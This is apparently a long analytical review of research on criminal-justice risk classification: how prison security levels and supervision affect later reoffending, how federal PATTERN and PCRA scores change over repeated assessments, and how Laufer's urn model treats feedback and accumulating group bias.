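The most direct test for prison classification is to send people with the same score to different security levels. California did this for a period while replacing its classification system, by randomly choosing whether to classify each new arrival under the old rules or the new ones. The two sometimes gave very different results. Camp and Gaes (2005), in *Criminogenic Effects of the Prison Environment on Inmate Behavior*, examined 561 men whose scores indicated the same risk. All belonged in Level III (close security) under the new rules, but some went to Level I (minimum security).

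About 60% of the men at either level engaged in some misconduct within two years, and those in Level I were no more likely to commit serious misconduct. Using the same experiment, Gaes and Camp (2009) found in *Unintended Consequences* that men classified as Level III were more likely to return to prison after release if they had been held in Level III prisons than if they had been randomly assigned to Level I. A form based on conduct in prison would not have captured this effect, but a later assessment that counted returns to prison would have.

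Random assignment makes this evidence strong, but the experiment tested an unusually large change. Tahamont (2019) points out in *The Effect of Facility Security Classification on Serious Rules Violation Reports* that few people moved by two levels when the rules changed, and that the men in the sample may have differed from other prisoners.

Another way to compare similar people is to look at those just above and just below the cut-off score for a higher level. They should differ little, so a sudden jump in later outcomes at the cut-off is probably an effect of the level. Chen and Shapiro (2006), in *Does Prison Harden Inmates?*, used this method with 948 people released from US federal prisons in the first half of 1987. At the time, a score of 6 usually meant minimum security and a score of 7 low security. In low security, 2.5% of people had been allowed temporary leave, compared with 14%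 in minimum security, and more of them had been seriously injured.

Crossing the cut-off roughly doubled the rate of rearrest over three years and raised the chance of rearrest within two years by 25 percentage points. The increase remained when parole violations were excluded. Chen and Shapiro also looked at 211 people in federal prison hospitals, who had scores but were not housed at the security level those scores indicated. If hidden differences between people on either side of the cut-off had caused the increase, rearrests should also have jumped at the cut-off among these patients, but they did not.

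The sample was small, however, with only 36 people in the hospital group scoring 6 or 7. Once Chen and Shapiro adjusted for education, previous convictions, marital status, race and employment, the estimated increase in the rearrest rate fell from 100% to 50% and could have been due to chance. In the more cautious published version, *Do Harsher Prison Conditions Reduce Recidivism?* (2007), they conclude that harsher conditions do not reduce crime after release and "may even increase it".

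Research on conduct inside prison is more divided. Tahamont compared people on either side of California's security-level cut-offs, using records of roughly 60,000 prisoners. Those in medium-security Level II were about 11 percentage points more likely to have a serious rules violation report than those in the stricter Level III. Nearly all the difference came from the least serious reportable offences, such as gambling and bartering. Maximum security had no detectable effect on misconduct, although an older study of 3,000 Californian prisoners found that it reduced it.

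Lower-security prisons in California mostly house people in dormitories, where they have little privacy and more opportunity to break minor rules. These prisons also have fewer staff per prisoner, which should make breaches harder to detect. Tahamont could not tell how much of the difference came from behaviour and how much from staff decisions about what to report. Either way, the pattern is the opposite of the earlier invented example, where a stricter unit produced more guilty findings. California adds points for misconduct at each review, so scoring just above this cut-off would tend to lower a man's later score.

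Federal prisons show the opposite effect on violence. Gwinn, Harer and Langan (2025), in *Effects of Prison Security Level on the Violent Misconduct*, compared people entering federal prison for the first time whose scores were near a cut-off. Violent misconduct was more common in medium than in low security, and more common in high than in medium, which they call an "inflator effect". The Californian findings on gambling do not contradict this result. A violent incident affects later federal scores more than a minor one would.

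An inflator effect can also make a classification tool look more accurate than it is. Suppose a high score sends people to a violent prison, where anyone would get into more fights. The records will then show that people with high scores fight more, even if they were no more violent to begin with. *Endogeneity in prison risk classification* (2013) tested for this in more than 100 federal prisons. Officials had often overridden security levels for reasons unrelated to misconduct, so people with quite different scores lived in the same prison. Comparing people within each prison showed that part of the tool's apparent accuracy had come from the prisons, though the scores still had some predictive value.

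The result may not hold everywhere. Long (2020), in a dissertation on Ohio's prisons, found no consistent effect of higher security on misconduct.

### Supervision in the community

Far more people in the United States are under supervision than in prison. In 2019, 1.4% of adults were on probation and 0.3% on parole, compared with 0.6% in state and federal prisons (Doleac and LaForest, 2022, *Community Supervision & Public Safety*). Many people therefore first experience the consequences of a high classification while under supervision.

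Closer supervision can by itself increase returns to custody. Chen and Shapiro cite a 1993 randomised trial by Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner in which intensive supervision after release raised reincarceration by about 8 percentage points. Together with the Michigan results, this is fairly good evidence that strict supervision leads to more recorded failures, whether or not it changes how much crime people commit. Those failures then count towards later risk scores.

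Some tools leave out the earlier classification, which limits this process. Chen and Shapiro examined several forms that state parole agencies use to set supervision levels, and none counted the security level of the prison a person had left. Under those forms, a high security level would affect supervision only if it had changed another item on the form.

### Where custody makes no difference or helps

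The average effect of custody on later crime is close to zero. *Custodial Sanctions and Reoffending*, a meta-analysis of 116 studies, found that custody either had no effect on reoffending or slightly increased it, compared with probation and other sentences in the community. Results were similar in more and less rigorous studies. On this evidence, a prison sentence does not usually make people much more dangerous, although the strongest versions of the feedback argument require that it does.

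An average effect near zero can combine harm in some places with benefits in others. Loeffler and Nagin note that effects differ between institutions and countries, and the reductions in reoffending come mostly from systems that emphasise rehabilitation. In Norway, Manudeep Bhuller and colleagues compared defendants whose judges were randomly assigned and found that imprisonment lowered the chance of reoffending within five years by 29 percentage points. The benefit was concentrated among people who had no job before prison, many of whom joined training programmes there and then found work.

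Evan Rose and Yotam Shem-Tov also found that, in North Carolina, a year of imprisonment reduced new assault, property and drug offences over the three years after conviction, partly because people were locked up for some of that time. They used jumps in the state's sentencing guidelines, where a small difference in a person's record changes the recommended punishment. Mueller-Smith found an increase, also in the United States, so a single figure for American prisons would be misleading.

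Estimates of how harsher treatment affects new crime range from a clear increase to a large decrease. The American studies more often find an increase in returns to prison and new convictions. A tool that counts only convictions for new offences would pick up less feedback than one that also counts revocations and past incarceration.

### Intensive programmes for people with high scores

Many people who design risk tools expect a high classification to reduce later risk. Under their approach, known as risk-need-responsivity, agencies should give the most intensive help to the people most likely to reoffend, direct it at causes that can change, such as addiction or unemployment, and deliver it in a way that suits the person. Laufer traces the third principle to work by Don Andrews and colleagues in 1990 and says that virtually every tool developed since is described as following all three.

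If concentrating resources on high-risk people lowers their later risk, the feedback is negative, and people who start with similar risk stay closer together. High-risk people also have more room to improve, so supporters argue that spreading the same resources evenly would prevent less crime.

A recent trial gives this argument some support. *Breaking the Cycle of Incarceration With Targeted Mental Health Outreach* (2025) describes a programme in Johnson County, Kansas, that used a risk score to find people likely to have contact with the criminal justice system and offered them mental health care. A high score did not add a restriction or a criminal record. In the group with the highest scores, 24% of those who did not receive the outreach had a later arrest, and outreach reduced this by an estimated 6 percentage points. The evidence is not strong, since a difference at least this large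 would arise about one time in ten if the programme had no effect.

Laufer is sceptical that courts will use risk-need-responsivity in this way. In the thesis, Laufer warns that a method for identifying people who respond well to treatment can also be used to identify people who seem beyond help and to recommend confining them. Laufer quotes the Pennsylvania Sentencing Commission's aim to "match the level of service to the offender's risk", and takes "level of service" to mean the severity of the sentence. In the risk-need-responsivity literature, the phrase normally means the amount of treatment and supervision. Laufer's reading is too narrow as an account of the theory, but it may describe what happens when a court has plenty of prison places and few treatment places.

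The direction of the feedback may also depend on whether the classification was right. Supporters of the approach warn against putting low-risk people into intensive programmes, where they may lose work and mix with people more involved in crime. If staff wrongly classify a low-risk man as high risk, the programme could therefore make him riskier, and the mistake would then look accurate. Someone they correctly classify as high risk could benefit from the programme, which might make the classification look wrong.

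Peer influence complicates the evidence on prison security in a similar way. Chen and Shapiro note that if higher-security prisons increase crime mainly through the influence of other prisoners, moving a lower-risk man into one may harm him but help the others there. Reassigning prisoners would then redistribute risk without raising the total, as in the basic urn.

### How far officials follow the scores

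These effects produce feedback from a risk score only if the score changes what officials do. Agencies often report how frequently staff follow their tool. *Findings in Prison Classification and Risk Assessment*, a guide for US prison officials, advises that discretionary overrides should occur in 5 to 15% of classifications. California prisoners' housing levels generally follow their assessed risk of misconduct, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Improving California's Prison Inmate Classification System* (2019). Cohen and colleagues found overrides in about one in ten federal supervision cases.

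Prisons can depart widely from a classification tool's recommendations. In Nebraska, more than 40% of prisoners were held at a different security level from the one the tool recommended, and the vast majority of them were at a higher one. Many had stayed at their level after an assessment indicated a lower one. These departures weaken feedback through the score but create another kind, because an old placement can continue to affect a person after the score has improved.

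Agreement with a tool also overstates its influence. A judge's detention decisions could match the tool perfectly even if the judge would have made the same decisions without seeing any scores. Parole officers in Georgia followed the recommended level in 74% of cases near a cut-off, but some of them would have chosen that level anyway. Measuring influence requires comparing decisions made with and without the score, as in Albright's study of bail recommendations.

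*Triage Score* (2026) describes a Utah trial that randomized whether judges received a defendant's PSA result when they decided on bail and release. All judges worked from paper files containing the charges and a police statement, and they could look up criminal history online. The trial recorded later arrests, violent arrests and missed court dates.

The Utah design is particularly well suited to studying feedback because it assigned defendants, rather than individual arrests, to groups with or without PSA scores. Defendants stayed in the same group for every later arrest, so any effect of repeated scoring could accumulate and show up as a difference between the groups. The contrast may still be small, since judges without the PSA could find much of the same history themselves.

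A rough calculation shows how much a score's influence on decisions matters. In the urn model, the decision weight is how much a high classification, rather than a low one, changes the next result. Suppose that the only effect of a high classification is to send some people to prison instead of probation, that prison raises the chance of a return by 18 percentage points, as estimated in Michigan, and that a return is equivalent to another high classification. The weight of the first result is then 0.18 times the share of people whose sentence the classification changes. The last column uses the formula for urns with shrinking weights and starts everyone at 1/2.

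| Share of people whose sentence changes | Weight of the first result | Standard deviation of long-run levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 25% | 0.045 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.018 | 0.07 |
| Basic urn, for comparison | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Even if officials followed every classification, the weight would be about half that of the basic urn. If a quarter of sentences changed, the result would be close to Laufer's light case, in which most people stay fairly near their starting level. The heavy case requires a first weight of 0.83, far above what research on prison suggests.

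The calculation gives only a rough estimate of the effect's size. A return to prison does not always lead to a high classification. The Michigan effect built up over three years, but many people are reassessed sooner. The calculation also leaves out the points that forms add directly for an earlier classification, such as Nevada's points for custody level.

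## What successive scores of real people show

In the basic urn, people's levels spread out in both directions while the average stays where it began. Repeated scores from US agencies follow different patterns. In federal prisons, scores mostly fell between arrival and release and spread out a little. Among people under federal supervision in the community, the highest scores fell, the lowest rose slightly, and the average hardly changed.

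### Federal prisoners from first score to last

The most detailed figures come from the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department. Its *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) covers 40,293 people who left federal prison between October 2018 and September 2019, 35,136 of them men. The institute's consultants used prison records to calculate each person's scores on the tool, called PATTERN, at the first and last security classification of their sentence. PATTERN's general scale predicts any rearrest or return to federal custody, and its violent scale predicts rearrest for a violent offence.

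| Scale | Mean score | Standard deviation | Share rated high | Share rated minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 43.0 → 36.6 | 20.4 → 22.3 | 32.6% → 23.6% | 3.9% → 10.2% |
| Men, violent | 25.4 → 22.9 | 12.9 → 14.1 | 33.5% → 28.9% | 8.1% → 15.5% |
| Women, general | 26.5 → 20.3 | 17.6 → 20.0 | 8.7% → 6.5% | 14.5% → 28.2% |
| Women, violent | 4.6 → 2.4 | 4.4 → 5.8 | 0.5% → 1.1% | 24.1% → 46.9% |

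The women's violent scale is the only one on which both the minimum and high groups grew, and its high group was still about 1% of the total. On the other three scales, the high group shrank and the minimum group roughly doubled or more.

About 85% of the men and 80% of the women had at least two assessments. Two-thirds of these men ended with the same general classification they started with, 30.5% ended with a lower one and 3.0% with a higher one. The women's figures were almost identical. About ten men moved down for every one who moved up, whereas upward and downward moves would balance in the basic urn model. Upward moves were more common on the men's violent scale (6.1%), but downward moves still outnumbered them by four to one.

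### Where the extra spread came from

The variance of the men's general scores, which is the square of the standard deviation, rose from about 416 to 497, an increase of 20%. This could happen because men who started high fell by less than men who started low, or because men with similar first scores changed by different amounts. The published figures are enough to tell which, because

variance of last scores = variance of first scores + variance of changes + 2 × covariance of first scores and changes

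Among men with at least two assessments, the changes had a standard deviation of 9.5 points. If the remaining men are counted as unchanged, which fits the published averages, the variance of changes for the whole group is about 84. The first two terms then add up to 500, close to the actual 497, so the covariance must be almost zero. Men who started 10 points above the average therefore finished, on average, about 10 points above the new average. Nearly all the extra spread came from men with similar first scores changing by different amounts.

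The men's violent scale gives the same result. On the two women's scales, differences between people with high and low first scores grew by about 3% and 5%. None of the four scales shows a tendency for scores to move towards the middle.

An urn would produce changes unrelated to the starting level, but so would the PATTERN form, even without feedback. Its misconduct items count only guilty findings from the current imprisonment, and its programme items count only courses completed during it, so almost everyone starts with none of either. By their last score, 41% of the men had at least one guilty finding and 55% had completed at least one general programme. Two men with the same first score would later score differently if one was found guilty of misconduct and the other completed programmes.

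Some of those differences may still be due to luck. Only 10 of the federal prison system's 48 programmes for reducing reoffending, and one of its 73 other approved activities, lower a person's PATTERN score, according to *Federal Prisons* (2026), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Auditors read 16 prisoners' files and found that 10 had waited more than two years for at least one programme. Officials replied that some programmes are meant for people close to release. Staff at all four prisons the auditors visited said there were too few staff to teach programmes. A man in a prison with short waiting lists could lower his score sooner than an identical man elsewhere, much as if he had drawn a different ball from the urn.

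The variance among men's first scores was already 84% as large as the variance among their last scores, so even if feedback during the sentence caused all the extra spread, it would account for only a modest part of the final differences. Its effect could have been larger only if something else was making men's scores more alike at the same time. However, the first score includes criminal history, and with it the effects of any feedback from earlier cases.

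### Ageing and other reasons for falling scores

Part of the fall in scores comes from ageing alone. To find out how much, the National Institute of Justice compared the change in the age item with the total change in score for people who had at least two assessments:

| Scale | Average change in score | Part due to the age item | Share due to age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | −7.5 | −2.4 | 32% |
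| Men, violent | −3.0 | −1.4 | 47% |
| Women, general | −7.7 | −1.3 | 17% |
| Women, violent | −2.8 | −0.2 | 7% |

The institute correctly concludes that people can lower their scores by more than ageing alone would, but the age item accounts for only part of the fall that comes from time passing. PATTERN also scores how long ago a person last escaped or committed violence. A minor act of violence adds fewer points after five years and fewer still after ten, even if the person does nothing to earn the reduction.

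By design, completing a programme can lower a person's score, and failing to complete one doesn't raise it. Other tools have similar items. Singh and Castillo describe 23 of RisCanvi's 43 items as changeable items that should in principle lower a person's estimated risk as rehabilitation progresses. A falling average score on such a tool is therefore weak evidence about feedback. If every man's score fell by 10 points because of age and courses, and feedback then raised half of the scores by 5 and lowered the other half by 5, the average would still fall by 10.

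### Reoffending after a change in score

People whose PATTERN classification fell were less likely to reoffend than people whose classification stayed the same or rose, which suggests that a lower score reflects more than the design of the form. The table shows reoffending within three years of release, using the general scale for any reoffending and the violent scale for violence.

| | Classification fell | Stayed the same | Rose |
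|---|---|---|---|
| Men, any reoffending | 35.5% | 47.4% | 64.8% |
| Men, violent | 10.4% | 20.2% | 23.5% |
| Women, any reoffending | 22.7% | 29.1% | 55.9% |
| Women, violent | 3.4% | 5.2% | 11.4% |

These groups did not start in the same place. Someone who begins at minimum cannot move down, and someone who begins at high cannot move up, so the comparison mixes the effect of the move with the effect of the starting point. The institute dealt with this in a regression that included both the first score and the change since. For men on the general scale, it gives approximately

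odds of reoffending = constant × 1.05^(first score) × 1.06^(last score − first score)

A man whose score fell by 10 points would have about 44% lower odds than a man with the same first score and no change.

The formula also shows how much the first score matters once the last one is known. If 1.05 and 1.06 were equal, the first score would cancel out. They are so close that, for two men with the same last general score, starting high or low makes almost no difference to the prediction. The first score still helps somewhat in predicting violence. The corresponding numbers for men are 1.09 and 1.07, so of two men with the same last score, one who started 10 points higher would have about 20% higher odds of a violent rearrest.

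An earlier edition, the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023), found the same ordering among 37,874 people released a year earlier. Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025), in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*, also report that changes in classification are associated with meaningful differences in reoffending. They call their study the first external validation of PATTERN, but Labrecque and Hester were the consultants for both government reviews, so the study does not provide fully independent support.

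### Scores that nobody used

PATTERN could not have caused any of these changes, because federal prisons did not begin using it until January 2020, after everyone in the sample had left. No official saw the scores, so they had no effect on anyone in the sample. The data are therefore a useful baseline for how scores change when nobody acts on them, but cannot be used to test whether one PATTERN classification affects the next.

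However, the federal prison system had also scored the same people on BRAVO, its security assessment, when they arrived, seven months later and then once a year, and those scores influenced where they lived. If medium-security prisons produce more violence than low-security ones, as Gwinn, Harer and Langan found, a high BRAVO score could have led to incident reports that also raised the later PATTERN score. The 3% of men who moved up on the general scale may include some such cases, but the review does not break down changes by security level, so the number is unknown.

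The next review should be more informative because it would cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, some of whom had a PATTERN score before release and may have earned extra time credits because of it. Those credits directly link one assessment to the next, since an eligible person normally earns 10 days of credit for every 30 days but earns 15 if rated minimum or low risk with no rise in classification over two consecutive assessments. Reassessments are also more frequent now. GAO reports that policy calls for one every 180 days, or every 90 days in the last year of a sentence, although staff often miss these deadlines.

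That review had not appeared by January 2026, when GAO described the August 2024 edition as the most recent. The Federal Bureau of Prisons' official list of these reviews, *AG Reports on FSA*, has no later one for PATTERN either. The review will be hard to interpret because the COVID-19 pandemic affected early releases and perhaps also policing and arrests during the follow-up.

### Scores under federal supervision

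Unlike the prison staff in the PATTERN sample, probation officers knew and used the scores they gave. *Examining Changes in Offender Risk Characteristics and Recidivism Outcomes* (Cohen, Lowenkamp and VanBenschoten, 2016) followed 64,716 people under federal supervision whom officers had scored at least twice on the PCRA. The second assessment came an average of nine months after the first. PCRA scores run from 0 to 18, and nine of those points depend on things that can improve, such as employment, drug use, friends and attitudes to supervision.

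Overall, 82% of people kept the same classification, 10% moved down and 8% moved up. Whether people moved up or down depended heavily on where they started. The last column below is calculated from the published distribution of score changes, counting any change of three or more points as three.

| First classification | Moved down | Stayed | Moved up | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
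| High (13 or more) | 38% | 62% | – | −0.75 |
| Moderate (10–12) | 27% | 64% | 10% | −0.4 |
| Low/moderate (6–9) | 7% | 84% | 9% | 0 |
| Low (0–5) | – | 92% | 8% | +0.1 |

This is movement toward the middle, the opposite of what the heavy urn predicts. Part of it is probably regression toward the mean, which appears whenever a measurement includes some chance. A person's score depends partly on temporary circumstances and on how an officer happened to rate them. The highest-scoring group includes a disproportionate number of people assessed at a bad moment, so the group's next scores will tend to be lower even if nothing lasting has changed. The limits of the scale add to this, because someone who already has every changeable point cannot gain another.

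The way PATTERN is scored may explain why it shows no similar pull. It relies on administrative records, which leave less room for differences in judgment, and its counts of incidents and courses build up over a sentence instead of going up and down.

The movement towards the middle was small compared with the original differences. The high group began 10.5 points above the low group on average, and nine months later the gap was still about 9.7. More than half of the gap came from criminal history, which cannot improve.

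The overall spread of PCRA scores stayed almost constant between the two assessments, because as some people left the extremes, others took their places. The pull towards the middle reduced the variance by roughly 1.3, while differences in how much individuals changed added back about the same amount. The rule with fresh evidence also predicts a stable spread once it has settled.

Changes in particular items also bear on Laufer's example of the man who loses his job because of a curfew. Among men initially rated moderate or high, Cohen and colleagues estimated a 32% chance of arrest in the following year if none of their changeable scores moved. The chance was 35% if their employment and education score worsened and 48% if their substance abuse score did. Losing a job raises the score but, on these figures, is only weakly associated with later arrest. The estimates compare different people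 and do not isolate the effect of losing a job, so a curfew could still matter more for someone with few other means of support.

### People who are never scored again

Studies of repeated scores leave out many of the people with the best and worst outcomes. Cohen and colleagues began with 107,754 people, of whom 43,038 had no second assessment. Among the high-risk people without one, 60% lacked it because a court had revoked their supervision. Among the low-risk people without one, 61% had completed supervision successfully.

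Leaving these people out makes movement towards the middle look stronger than it was. Among high-risk people with two scores, 38% moved down. The figure falls to 27% if we count everyone whose supervision was revoked before a second assessment as still high-risk. A revocation is also the kind of result that would add another blue ball in the urn model, so the studies lose people when feedback might be strongest.

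Longer series of assessments lose even more people. In *Does the Risk of Recidivism for Supervised Offenders Improve Over Time?* (2014), Cohen and VanBenschoten tracked 21,152 people who started federal supervision in 2010 and 2011. By October 2013, 73% had a second assessment and only 37% had a third, on average 17 months after the first. Hardly anyone receives enough assessments from the same agency in one case to reach the urn model's long-run levels.

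### How long a first classification matters

People usually keep the same risk classification when they are scored again, though this alone doesn't show that the classification still predicts what they do. About two-thirds of federal prisoners had the same PATTERN classification at the end of their sentence as at the start, and four in five people under supervision kept the same classification for nine months. Broad categories somewhat exaggerate this stability, because a person's score can change by several points without crossing a cut-off. Among high-risk people under supervision, 62% kept the same classification but only 33% kept the same score.

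The first classification loses its predictive value much faster. Cohen and colleagues followed 32,647 people for a full year after their second PCRA. The table groups them by their second classification and gives the share who were arrested in that year. It treats every change in classification as a single step, which was the usual size of a move down.

| Second classification | Same before | Higher before | Lower before |
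|---|---|---|---|
| High | 49% | – | 49% |
| Moderate | 30% | 33% | 34% |
| Low/moderate | 13% | 18% | 15% |
| Low | 4% | 9% | – |

People whose rating had just risen from moderate to high risk were arrested as often as people rated high both times. People who had dropped to a lower risk group were arrested slightly more often than people already in it, but this may only be because their scores were still near the cut-off. A one-point drop, from 13 to 12, is enough to change a person's classification.

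High-risk people whose score fell by one point had almost the same arrest rate as those whose score did not change (44% and 45%), while those whose score fell by three or more points had a rate of 28%. A one-point rise was a clearer signal than a one-point fall, with an arrest rate of 56%. This may be because officers add a point when something specific has gone wrong, such as a return to drug use, whereas a one-point fall may only reflect an officer's more generous rating. Closer supervision after a higher score might also lead to more arrests.

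A person's first risk classification becomes a poor predictor of reoffending if they go long enough without a new offence. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Federal Post Conviction Risk Assessment Research Compendium* (2018) summarises a study by Flores and colleagues that followed 27,156 people for ten years. Among those who remained free of new offences, the risk of reoffending became about the same for the original high, moderate and low/moderate groups after roughly seven years. Those years may have changed the people first rated high risk, or may have shown that they were less risky than their first scores suggested, but either way the old rating is poor evidence of their current risk.

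### Whether the latest score predicts better than the first

Comparing how accurately people's first and latest scores predict reoffending is one of the better ways to tell why their scores changed. The latest score would predict better if the changes reflected real changes in people, or real differences that staff had not seen at first, and worse if they mostly reflected chance events recorded in the file.

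PATTERN's last scores predicted reoffending better on all four scales, as measured by the chance that a person who reoffended had a higher score than a person who did not. This is the same measure used earlier for overrides.

| Three-year reoffending | First score | Last score |
|---|---|---|
| Men, any | 0.739 | 0.775 |
| Men, violent | 0.748 | 0.770 |
| Women, any | 0.747 | 0.776 |
| Women, violent | 0.717 | 0.745 |

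For men, the accuracy of the general scale rose from 0.739 to 0.775, a larger improvement than it looks. If the changes in their scores had been unrelated to later behaviour, the extra spread would have reduced accuracy to about 0.72, assuming roughly bell-shaped scores. So the changes contained a good deal of information about who would be arrested or return to custody.

This is evidence against the idea that federal prisoners' scores drift apart mainly through arbitrary labels, but not against feedback that changes the person. A prison that made a man more violent would raise both his score and his chance of rearrest, so his last score would be more accurate than an earlier one. Chen and Shapiro's results on security levels in federal prisons make that possibility hard to dismiss.

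Research on the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a widely used tool in probation and parole, has produced broadly similar results. Schlager and Pacheco (2011) found that average scores fell between two assessments of 179 parolees in community programmes. Vose, Smith and Cullen (2013), in *Predictive Validity and the Impact of Change in Total LSI-R Score*, studied 2,849 people on probation or parole and found that changes in score were associated with changes in the risk of reoffending. Agencies had long been reassessing people, but *The Importance of Reassessment* notes that among hundreds of studies of the LSI-R, only two earlier ones had tested whether changes in its scores were related to reoffending.

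More frequent scoring does not always help. *Does Reassessment of Risk Improve Predictions?* examined two tools for adolescents and found that short-term reassessments did not improve predictions. By contrast, *Using a reassessment framework to determine critical case management needs* (2023), a study of 2,076 people on parole in Australia, reports better short-term prediction from a tool built around circumstances that can change quickly. The time between scores may explain some of the difference. PATTERN's first and last scores were often years apart, which gave people time to change and staff time to learn about them. A reassessment after a few months may mostly repeat what was already in the file.

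## Small group biases and one-time accuracy tests

Laufer also used the urn model to study differences between groups, mainly Black and white defendants. In the thesis, Laufer derives the effects of different starting levels and of a small bias repeated at every assessment. Laufer omits the derivations from the 2020 paper but warns in its abstract that "even a very small or undetectable level of bias" can grow over repeated decisions. Laufer concludes that validation studies, which usually measure a tool's accuracy once, are not enough to justify approving it for use.

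### A difference at the start

If one group starts at a risk level of 0.3 and another at 0.2, their averages stay 0.1 apart at every later assessment, whatever the decision weight, because the urn keeps each group's average constant. Laufer infers that an unbiased tool would preserve existing inequality without making it worse.

The effects of even a constant gap add up. Over ten assessments, members of the first group would each receive one more high-risk classification, on average. The gap can also become concentrated in fewer people. With a constant decision weight, for example, an extra 10% of the first group would eventually be classified as high risk every time.

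### A bias at every assessment

For a repeated bias, Laufer adds a term to the updating rule:

new p = γ × old p + ρ × R + (1 − γ − ρ) × latest result

R is 1 for a Black defendant and 0 for a white one, and ρ is the size of the bias. No tool in use takes race as an input, so Laufer assumes that items such as education, age at first arrest and family criminal history stand in for it.

The latest result equals the old p on average, so each group's average follows

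average new p = (1 − ρ) × average old p + ρ × R

If both groups start at the same level, the gap between them after n updates is

1 − (1 − ρ)ⁿ

Laufer simulates a bias of 0.01. Both groups start at 50%, and the first update moves them to 50.5% and 49.5%. The gap is about 5 points after five updates and 10 points after ten. After 100 updates it is 63 points, with one group at 82% and the other at 18%.

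"Amplify" is a misleading word for this process, because the first update adds one point to the gap and each later update adds slightly less. The gap grows because the bias enters again at every update and nothing removes what earlier updates added.

The formula for the gap does not include the decision weight, so the groups would separate just as fast if the latest classification had no influence on the next risk level. The result depends on carrying the old level into the new one, not on feedback from classifications. California's prison score carries over in this way, so if staff there wrote up one group slightly more often for the same conduct, the extra points would accumulate from review to review. Federal prison staff calculate each PATTERN score from scratch, so a fixed bias in one item would add the same amount each time, unless the resulting decisions also changed the person's record.

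Bias can also recur because a person passes through several agencies. O'Brien (2021), in an article also called *Compounding Injustice*, counts at least half a dozen decisions influenced by algorithms between arrest and parole, and argues that errors against Black defendants build up across them. In one of the article's examples, police arrested Terrence Wilkerson at 19 for a robbery he had not committed. The court considered him likely to miss his court date and set bail he could not pay. After ten months in jail he pleaded guilty. Seventeen years later police arrested him for another robbery he had not committed, and a risk tool counted the earlier conviction. His bail was $25,000 until a judge noticed that the evidence was weak and cut it to $2,500. The case shows how one decision can affect another, but not how often this happens, and O'Brien acknowledges that empirical research on such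 cascades is lacking.

### Why the groups need not end at 0 and 1

Laufer states that with any positive bias, Black people's risk levels converge to 1 and white people's to 0. This follows from the choice of R. The rule has the same form as the earlier one with fresh evidence, except that the "evidence" always points to 1 for Black people and to 0 for white people.

Items that stand in for race would not separate the groups so completely, because some members of both groups have them. Suppose R records whether a person was first arrested young, instead of their race, and this is true of 55% of one group and 45% of the other. The group averages then move towards 0.55 and 0.45, and the gap can never exceed 10 points. Unbiased evidence also limits the gap. If such evidence made up a tenth of each update and supported the same level for both groups, a bias of 0.01 would produce a final gap of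 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9 points.

The claim also conflicts with the model's own limits, because a constant bias cannot continue forever while decision weights shrink. Laufer requires ρ to be no larger than 1 − γ, since a larger ρ would give the latest result a negative weight. In the basic model, 1 − γ is 1/(i + 1) at assessment i, which drops below 0.01 at assessment 100. From then on, a high classification would give a person a lower risk level than a low classification would, and some risk levels could exceed 1.

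One repair is to let the bias shrink too, for example by keeping it at 3% of 1 − γ. It then starts at 0.01, as in Laufer's simulation. The groups still approach 0 and 1, but reaching a gap of 63 points would take hundreds of trillions of assessments.

The table compares three rules that each produce a one-point gap after the first update. The last column assumes that decision weights do not shrink, because otherwise a pull of 0.1 would violate the model's limits at the tenth assessment.

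| Updates | Constant pull of 0.01 towards 0 and 1 (Laufer) | Shrinking pull towards 0 and 1 | Constant pull of 0.1 towards 0.45 and 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 1.0 points |
| 5 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| 20 | 18.2 | 6.4 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 10.5 | 10.0 |

Under all three rules, a one-point bias grows into a gap several times larger over the ten or twenty assessments a person might realistically have. Laufer's practical warning is therefore much better supported than the claim about 0 and 1.

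In models of other settings, groups also settle at unequal levels between the extremes. Microsoft Research describes one in which people decide whether to gain a qualification based on how likely a university or employer is to reward it. The institution keeps adjusting its admission or hiring rule to the people it sees. When no single rule suits every group, the process tends to settle with a lower qualification rate in one group than in another.

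### How large a study would need to be

Laufer says that a bias of 0.01 could go undetected in a validation study. For a comparison of two groups with rates near 50%, the standard formula is

people per group = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / difference²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of one percentage point requires about 39,000 people in each group, while detecting a difference of five points requires about 1,600.

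Very few validation studies are that large. Laufer cites a study of 975 people in New Jersey. A sample of that size, split into two equal groups, could reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. Even the federal review of PATTERN, with 14,750 Black men and 10,869 white men, would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a one-point difference in a simple comparison of rates.

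In *Actions Have Consequences*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) derive a sample-size formula for a similar comparison, which gives about 19,000 people per group. The formula has no term for the chance of detecting a real difference, and a study of that size would miss a one-point difference half the time. In their simulations, even 10,000 people per group were too few when the two rates were nearly equal.

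A small bias becomes easier to detect as it accumulates. By the tenth update under Laufer's rule, the gap is almost 10 points, and a study would need only about 430 people per group to detect it. The study could measure each person just once if it chose people who had already been assessed many times. Including people at their first assessment would dilute the difference, so testing people too early is a bigger weakness than testing them only once.

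But a gap in classifications does not by itself prove bias, since the groups may reoffend at different rates. Validation studies therefore compare classifications with what people later do, which creates a problem if the classification affects the outcome.

### When a classification helps cause the outcome

Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" in 2020 for predictions that change what they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that this change can make a prediction wrong or self-fulfilling. Successful treatment can make a high-risk classification look wrong, while close supervision can make it look right.

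Researchers describe the process with a distribution map, D(θ), where θ is a model's settings, such as the points for each item, and D(θ) is the data that appear once officials use the model. An ordinary accuracy test treats the data as the same whichever model is in use. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) uses the term performative risk for a model's error on the data that its own use has influenced. Performative risk can be low because the model forecasts people's behaviour well or because its use pushes them towards the forecast.

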